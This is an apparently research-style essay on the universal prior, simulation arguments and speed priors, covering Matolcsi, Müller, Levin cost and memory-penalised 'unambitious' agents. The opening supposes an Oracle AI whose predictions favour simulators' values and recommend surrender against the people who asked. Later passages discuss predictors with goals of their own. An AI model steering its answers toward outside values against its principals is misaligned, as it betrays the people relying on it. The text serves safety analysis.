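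On ordinary grounds, the Oracle expects war to turn out better than surrender. But it also considers that short simulations of an Oracle at such a moment take little compute, so there may be millions of them for every real case. The simulators can decide what the Oracle observes afterwards. If the aliens' values are more common among simulators than human values, the Oracle should therefore predict that it will observe approval after a surrender, even though surrender harms the people who asked.

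Matolcsi's story requires many simulations but no weighting by program length. He thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability when the government needed an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, but a real decision affects a billion times as much. The real case then counts a thousand times as much as all the simulations combined, even though its probability is only about one in a million. Likewise, Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation and will soon see a message of thanks in the sky, but he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because money would be worthless to him if he won.

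One commenter objected that we still need a prior over worlds to calculate expected values. Matolcsi agrees that his argument requires some such weighting if the universe is infinite, because we can't compare the numbers of real and simulated Oracles when there are infinitely many of both. One option is to weight each universe by the length of its description and each moment by the length of its description within that universe. As he understands it, this is the universal prior.

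Weighting universes this way seems natural to him, but weighting moments seems very strange. A friend who accepts the theory once told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, since it made our experiences easier to point to. (A commenter replied that the particle energies at the Large Hadron Collider are far below those of some cosmic rays.)

Matolcsi shows that we can worry about simulators without accepting the universal prior, but his argument doesn't establish how much of that prior falls on them. He suggests that if no civilisation can arise in a very simple universe, the argument can rely instead on simulators in universes like ours who run more simulations. If we count cases equally, a trillion simulations of one real history make it almost certain that we are simulated, but under the universal prior the extra copies may add nothing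 to that probability.

He also notices that his estimates change with what he is doing. He considers himself more likely to be simulated while writing about simulations than while relaxing on a beach, because simulators may be especially interested in how people think about the subject. The share under the universal prior can change in the same way, because it depends on the record. A record of an important decision may attract more simulators than one of an ordinary afternoon.

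### A prior that ignores its user

Wyeth complains that the prior doesn't assume its user is part of the world, which is a different reason not to adopt the prior's share as our own belief. In *Changing my mind*, he writes that Solomonoff induction would assign low probability to evidence that it is running inside a robot, though such evidence wouldn't surprise us.

Updating on this knowledge may seem to correct the mistake. Suppose our universe has 2^50 places from which a program could read data, and 2^20 of them contain a predictor. A random pointer into our universe lands on our place with probability 2^(−50). If simulators reproduce only the 2^20 places with predictors, a random pointer into their simulations lands on our place with probability 2^(−20), so specifying our place takes 30 fewer bits there.

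We now condition the prior on the data reaching a predictor. In the direct program, a random pointer lands on some predictor with probability 2^(−30). If it does, the probability that the predictor is ours is 2^(−20), so the product is still 2^(−50). The new information changes nothing, because every program that reads data from our place is already consistent with it.

To remove the 30 bits, we have to change the prior. We could weight the worlds by length first and then choose only among the predictors in each. Both routes would then need 20 bits for the pointer, and only a difference in physics could favour the simulators. But we would need an exact definition of a predictor, and the result would depend on that definition. Wyeth adds that the argument about simulators may or may not apply to the approximations a real robot would have to use.

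Wyeth raised a related question in the title of a November 2025 post, *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* SI is Solomonoff induction, and computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. Leuenberger's red and blue doors suggest how the two could conflict, since a program may need more bits to extract a mind from a computer than from a brain. However, a low weight would only make a simulated mind an unlikely source for a given record, and wouldn't show that the mind lacks experiences.

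### Observers without a location

In Müller's theory, the question of whether we are simulated has no answer. He represents an observer at a given moment by a finite string of bits, x, which contains everything the observer remembers and perceives. His central postulate is that the chance of the next bit is its universal probability given x. This is an actual chance and not a belief, so an insect at the edge of a table may have a high chance of experiencing a fall even if it isn't intelligent enough to expect one.

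The same string x might occur in a brain on a planet, in a simulation of that brain, and in matter that came together by accident elsewhere. Müller identifies the observer with x, not with any of these occurrences, but we can still ask what the observer will see next. *Algorithmic idealism* compares two explanations of why we will continue to have ordinary experiences: that we live in the real world, and that we live in a very accurate simulation of it. Müller considers both statements equally meaningless. But he thinks it is meaningful to ask whether the Moon will vanish in a few seconds and a strange, laughing face appear in its place to tell us that we are simulated.

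Müller also rejects counting copies. In one example, Bob lives on a planet, and 10^90 accidental copies of his brain exist elsewhere in a vast universe. If we counted the copies, we would expect Bob's next experience to be chaotic. But a program that searches the universe at random has an extremely small chance of producing exactly Bob's memories, and a program that looks specifically for them has to contain a description of them. Either way, the copies get much less weight than the program that reads Bob's state from his planet.

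Müller compares two probabilities for a simulated observer. The first is the probability, under the simulation's rules, that we will see the observer enter a certain state on our screen. The second is the universal probability of that state given the observer's string, which Müller postulates is the observer's own chance of experiencing it. He proves that the two converge, with probability one under the simulation's rules, if the simulation's probabilities are computable and the observer keeps acquiring bits and never forgets any. They can differ greatly while the observer's string is still much simpler than a description of the simulated world and the observer's place in it. Müller first called an observer for whom they differ greatly a "probabilistic zombie" and later a "probabilistic changeling".

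Müller distinguishes closed simulations, which receive no data from outside, from open ones. Starting or stopping a closed simulation has almost no effect on what the simulated observer is likely to experience, because the simulated world already exists as a mathematical process with a short description. He concludes that even a closed simulation of torture causes no suffering. If people outside regularly intervene, the best description of the observer's experiences eventually has to include the outside world, and their actions then affect the observer.

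A single intervention is different. Suppose we put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to a simulated woman's house. In Müller's account, we will see a surprised woman on our screen, but the woman we had been watching will probably continue to experience her world without the rabbit. Her past is consistent with both worlds, and the one without the rabbit has a shorter description.

This last step depends on the comparison of weights we have been trying to make. If simpler worlds where somebody intervenes carry more weight for her record than the undisturbed world does, her chance of seeing something like the rabbit could be high. In a footnote to *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller grants that a world that simulates hers adds something to the probability of her ordinary future, but he calls the amount unimaginably tiny. That is reasonable if our complicated universe is simulating a simpler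 one. It doesn't follow when the simulating world is simpler, and Müller gives no calculation for that case.

His view gives a reason not to care how the weight divides between direct programs and simulations that never depart from ordinary physics, because only the probability of a departure matters. In the table at the start, a 99.9% share for the simulations implies just a 1% chance of an intervention at the next moment.

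Accepting this requires accepting his postulate. Nobody else can check whether an observer continues to experience a simulation after we switch it off. In the questions and answers accompanying the 2026 update of *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller replies that the theory also makes predictions everyone can check, and that their success would support the ones only the observer can check. That support would be weak, because a theory with a different rule for simulated observers could make the same public predictions. Müller also acknowledges that his present model is unrealistic because it lets observers learn but never forget.

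Müller also applies the strict standard that a prediction must hold for every universal machine. His convergence theorem meets this standard because it concerns the long run, but the chance that a laughing face replaces the Moon in the next few seconds depends on the machine.

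## Charging programs for running time

The universal prior penalises a program only for its length. Two 500-bit programs have the same weight even if one finishes after a thousand steps and the other computes a universe for 10^100 steps to print the same string. Schmidhuber objected in *The Speed Prior* (2002) that this gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A nested world seems to benefit more than a direct program from the lack of a time penalty, because it has to compute the simulators' universe as well as ours. We might therefore expect a penalty on running time to remove most of the weight on simulations.

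### Levin's cost and the speed priors

Leonid Levin proposed a cost that combines length and time. If a program p prints x after t steps, its cost is

|p| + log2 t.

Doubling a program's running time increases its penalty as much as adding one bit to its length. A 500-bit program that runs for 10^12 steps has a total penalty of about 540 bits.

Levin cost is closely related to FAST, a method that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, FAST runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A program therefore prints x in phase i exactly when its Levin cost is at most i.

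In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber postulates that the total probability of all strings that the most efficient method can't compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. His speed prior satisfies this. To sample from it, we toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, we allow 2^i steps. We then run the reference machine on further coin tosses, halving the allowance each time it reads a bit.

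Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program contributes about 2^(−2|p|)/t to Schmidhuber's prior, up to a constant factor. Length counts twice, because a longer program needs both a later phase and more lucky tosses. They propose a variant in which each program contributes

2^(−|p|)/t,

which is 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. We can call this the Levin-cost prior. It also satisfies an exact version of the postulate: strings that no program prints within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

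### How well they predict

We can compute both of these priors to any accuracy, which is impossible for the universal prior. For Schmidhuber's, we run FAST and add up the contributions to x. After k phases, the missing contributions total at most 2^(−k), so we can stop when this bound is a small fraction of the sum so far. Filan and colleagues show that this takes time exponential in the length of x. Their method for the Levin-cost prior takes doubly exponential time, because that prior gives more weight to long programs that run quickly.

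Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, Putnam's argument would give us a sequence, also computable in polynomial time, that the prior got wrong at every step. But both priors make only logarithmically many errors on sequences computable in polynomial time. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) avoids this problem by fixing the program length and imposing a limit of n² steps. According to the paper, this removes any guarantee of convergence to the speed prior.

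The Levin-cost prior has a guarantee similar to the universal prior's. If some program prints our record, the prior's total loss in bits is at most that program's Levin cost. For a 500-bit program that takes 10^120 steps, this is about 899 bits, including 399 for time. If the data come from a probability distribution that we can estimate in polynomial time, the prior's expected number of errors in the first n bits exceeds the unavoidable number by at most a constant times √(n log n).

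Schmidhuber's speed prior has a proven guarantee only for deterministic sequences. If our record contains a thousand truly random bits, any program for it has to include them, and this lowers the record's probability under his prior by a factor of 2^2,000. Filan and colleagues suspect that his prior doesn't predict random sequences well, but they leave the question open. Schmidhuber concludes that if the speed prior is right, apparently random events such as the decay of a neutron must follow a short, fast algorithm that nobody has found yet.

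*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares the probabilities that different priors assign to further search improving on the best compression found so far. Under the speed prior, this probability is close to zero, making it the most conservative of the priors compared. Under this prior, we should not expect to discover a very slow program that describes our world more briefly than any fast one.

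### Interpreters that slow the machine down

For wrappers, a charge for time can settle the question. Suppose that every wrapper for U at least doubles the running time of the program that follows it. If y prints x in t steps, then ey takes at least 2t steps, so it contributes at most

(1/2) × 2^(−|e|) × 2^(−|y|)/t

to the Levin-cost prior. Adding up these contributions as we did for the universal prior, we find that wrapped programs hold at most W/2 of the weight of any string. Since W is always less than 1, they hold less than half of it on every machine that meets the condition. (This is an original derivation.)

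Machine V, which discards seven-bit blocks until it reads one that is all ones, shows what the condition excludes. In one version of V, each discarded block starts another interpreter. If each interpreter slows the program tenfold, the wrapped share falls from 99.2% to 9.9%. But the plain version only skips the blocks, which takes about 900 steps on average. That adds little to the running time of a program that runs for a billion steps, so the share stays at about 99.2%.

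### The nested universe again

Let t be the number of steps that the direct program takes to print our observations, and t′ the number that the nested program takes. Under the Levin-cost prior, the nested route's lead falls by

log2(t′/t).

Suppose the simulators run our whole universe, and each simulation takes as many steps as the direct program. If a simulation uses 10^(−12) of the host universe's computation, then t′/t is 10^12, and the nested route loses about 40 bits. In the earlier example, where the host is 20 bits simpler than our universe, the nested route goes from 20 bits behind the direct program to 60 bits behind.

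The next table compares three priors. For Schmidhuber's prior, we assume that one program on each route holds nearly all the weight, so that we can double the difference in program length.

| Host simpler by | Part of its computation spent on us | Universal prior | Levin-cost prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^(−12) | −20 | −60 | −80 |
| 20 bits | 1/2,000 | +9 | −2 | +7 |
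| 100 bits | 10^(−12) | +60 | +20 | +80 |

In the second row, the charge for time reverses the result under the Levin-cost prior. In the third row, Schmidhuber's prior increases the nested route's lead, because the 60 bits saved on length count double and outweigh the 40 bits lost on time.

Simulators who try every possible physics do much worse. A universe with 500-bit laws gets only a 2^(−500) share of their computing time, so simulating each of its steps takes 2^500 steps of computing. The Levin-cost prior therefore adds a 500-bit penalty to the nested route, on top of the 500 bits it already needed to pick out our laws.

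Filan and colleagues prove that slow programs lose their share as the record grows if their running time grows faster than that of some other program for the same data. But a simulation that always takes 10^12 times as long loses only a fixed 40 bits, however long the record gets. Even if the slowdown is proportional to the length of the record, their bound on the slow programs' weight relative to a 500-bit direct program is uninformative until the record is longer than 2^500 bits.

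### Simulators who compute only what we see

These calculations assumed that the simulators run our entire universe. If they only want to reproduce what someone on Earth observes, they can leave out nearly all of it. If the number of steps is proportional to volume, simulating the Earth takes about 3 × 10^(−60) times as many steps as simulating the observable universe. If this simulation uses 10^(−12) of the host's computation, the nested program takes about 3 × 10^(−48) times as many steps as the direct one. The nested route then gains 158 bits instead of losing 40. In the first row of the table, its lead under the Levin-cost prior becomes +138 bits, not counting any saving on the pointer.

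This requires a host universe that takes far fewer steps to compute than ours. The nested program has to run the host's whole history up to the simulation, including the time before anyone there could build a computer. If the host takes as many steps as our universe, the nested program saves no running time, however little of our world the simulators compute. We don't know whether intelligent life can arise in a universe that takes 10^48 times fewer steps.

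In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber imagines a Great Programmer who runs all universes using the algorithm FAST. He concludes that the most likely instances of an observer are essentially those on the fastest route to computing that observer. He doesn't discuss simulators who leave things out, but they might provide such a route.

A direct program could also compute only the Earth in detail and approximate the rest. But the program would then have to include the approximations, and good ones may take far more bits than the laws. A civilisation that knows the laws can work out the approximations itself.

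Suppose we add a penalty of c bits for each doubling of a program's running time. Levin's measure sets c = 1. The following lengths and times are made up. We compare a direct program that contains a fast approximation, a program that simulates a host universe whose inhabitants devise the same approximation, and a program that lists a million-bit record.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Cost at c = 1 | Cost at c = 100 | Cost at c = 20,000 |
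|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct approximation | 10,000 | 2^100 | 10,100 | 20,000 | 2,010,000 |
| Host with simulators | 480 | 2^300 | 780 | 30,480 | 6,000,480 |
| List of the record | 1,000,000 | 2^20 | 1,000,020 | 1,002,000 | 1,400,000 |

Under Levin's cost, the simulators lead by more than 9,000 bits. The direct approximation overtakes them once c is above about 48, and the list overtakes both once c is above about 12,400. The list is useless for prediction because it contains nothing about the next observation. The forum post *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues more generally that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table that memorises everything. So a charge for time may remove simulators and still leave programs that predict, but only if it is neither too small nor too large.

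A direct program could instead contain our laws and a search for fast approximations to them. If it tries all 10,000-bit programs, it needs about 2^10,000 steps, so at c = 1 the search adds about 10,000 bits to the penalty, as much as writing out the approximation. Exhaustive search could replace a civilisation under the universal prior, but it can't here, so the direct program needs a more efficient search. There may be a short, efficient method that does what scientists do without simulating any, and it would get more weight than the civilisation if its total penalty for length and running time were smaller. Nobody has shown that such a method exists.

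*Musings on the Speed Prior* raises a further difficulty about programs that search for algorithms. Looking for the fastest algorithm that solves a problem isn't the fastest way to find one that solves it. A quick search will tend to find algorithms that are easy to specify, so even if a speed prior selects the search program, that program may select algorithms by simplicity.

### Physics that is too slow

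A penalty for running time can also eliminate the intended generator. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on one page, but that quantum systems are hard to simulate. Known general methods for simulating them on ordinary computers take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Describing the joint state of just 300 particles with two states each can take 2^300 numbers, so a program that updates them all has a time penalty of at least 300 bits. For the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe, the penalty would be about 10^80 bits.

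Under the Levin-cost prior, a program that computes the exact quantum state of the universe has less weight than one that prints a list of our observations, even the longest list we could ever store, because the list has a far lower Levin cost. The guarantee proved by Filan and colleagues may still apply, because the number of particles doesn't grow with the record. If it does, it allows a loss of 10^80 bits, so it is useless in practice.

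The post adds that we see no sign that nature takes the shortcuts physicists use, which counts against speed as a guide to fundamental physics. It also suggests that a speed prior might still suit high-level phenomena such as human behaviour, because evolution favours brains that save energy, and saving energy often means computing less.

A speed prior can favour approximations that fail when conditions change. In the post's example, a predictor learns from recordings of balls bouncing in a box, and in these recordings each ball collides only with its neighbours. The speed prior favours programs that check only for collisions between neighbours. These programs predict the recordings correctly but make errors once the balls start to mix.

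### A fixed limit on length and time

We could also impose a hard limit on running time. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposes giving equal weight to all programs of length N that run for at most T steps. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) also starts from equal weights on a finite set of programs, and derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that holds even when later inputs differ from the training data.

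Giving every program equal weight still favours simple ones. If a program ignores everything after its first 100 bits, the remaining N − 100 bits can be anything, so its copies make up 2^(−100) of the list. We can compute the predictions by running every program, which takes at most 2^N × T steps. The usual bound applies to the participant, whose total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor within the limits by at most that predictor's length in bits.

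A hard limit of T steps excludes programs that run longer and doesn't penalize the rest. Suppose the direct program needs 10^15 steps and the nested one 10^27. With T = 10^20, the nested program has no weight. With T = 10^30, both programs qualify, and their odds are the same as under the universal prior. With T = 10^12, neither qualifies, and only approximations remain, which may include programs whose simulators compute only what we see.

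Another participant objects that such limits will usually exclude our own universe, because computing it is so inefficient. The surviving programs would not correspond to scientific hypotheses, and some might be general predictors with goals of their own. The first participant replies that most science outside particle physics already consists of finding approximations that take less computation, and that a computable predictor only has to work well. The objector answers that if the programs aren't meant to describe reality, we have no reason to expect them to generalise or to lack goals. The error bound doesn't settle this, just as it didn't for the universal prior.

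Some researchers penalize programs for memory use instead of running time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent confined to a room that gives less weight to models of the world that use more memory. This is meant to favour models in which the agent's rewards don't depend on its effects outside the room. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which they do needs more memory than the true environment. As evidence, the paper reports that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) gives the intuition that modelling the outside world as well as the room must take extra memory.

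The same intuition counts against nested worlds if both models represent the room in equal detail, since the machine must store the simulators as well as the room. But if simulators in a small universe can predict the room's contents from a compact approximation, they and their computers might take less memory than a complete physical description of the room.
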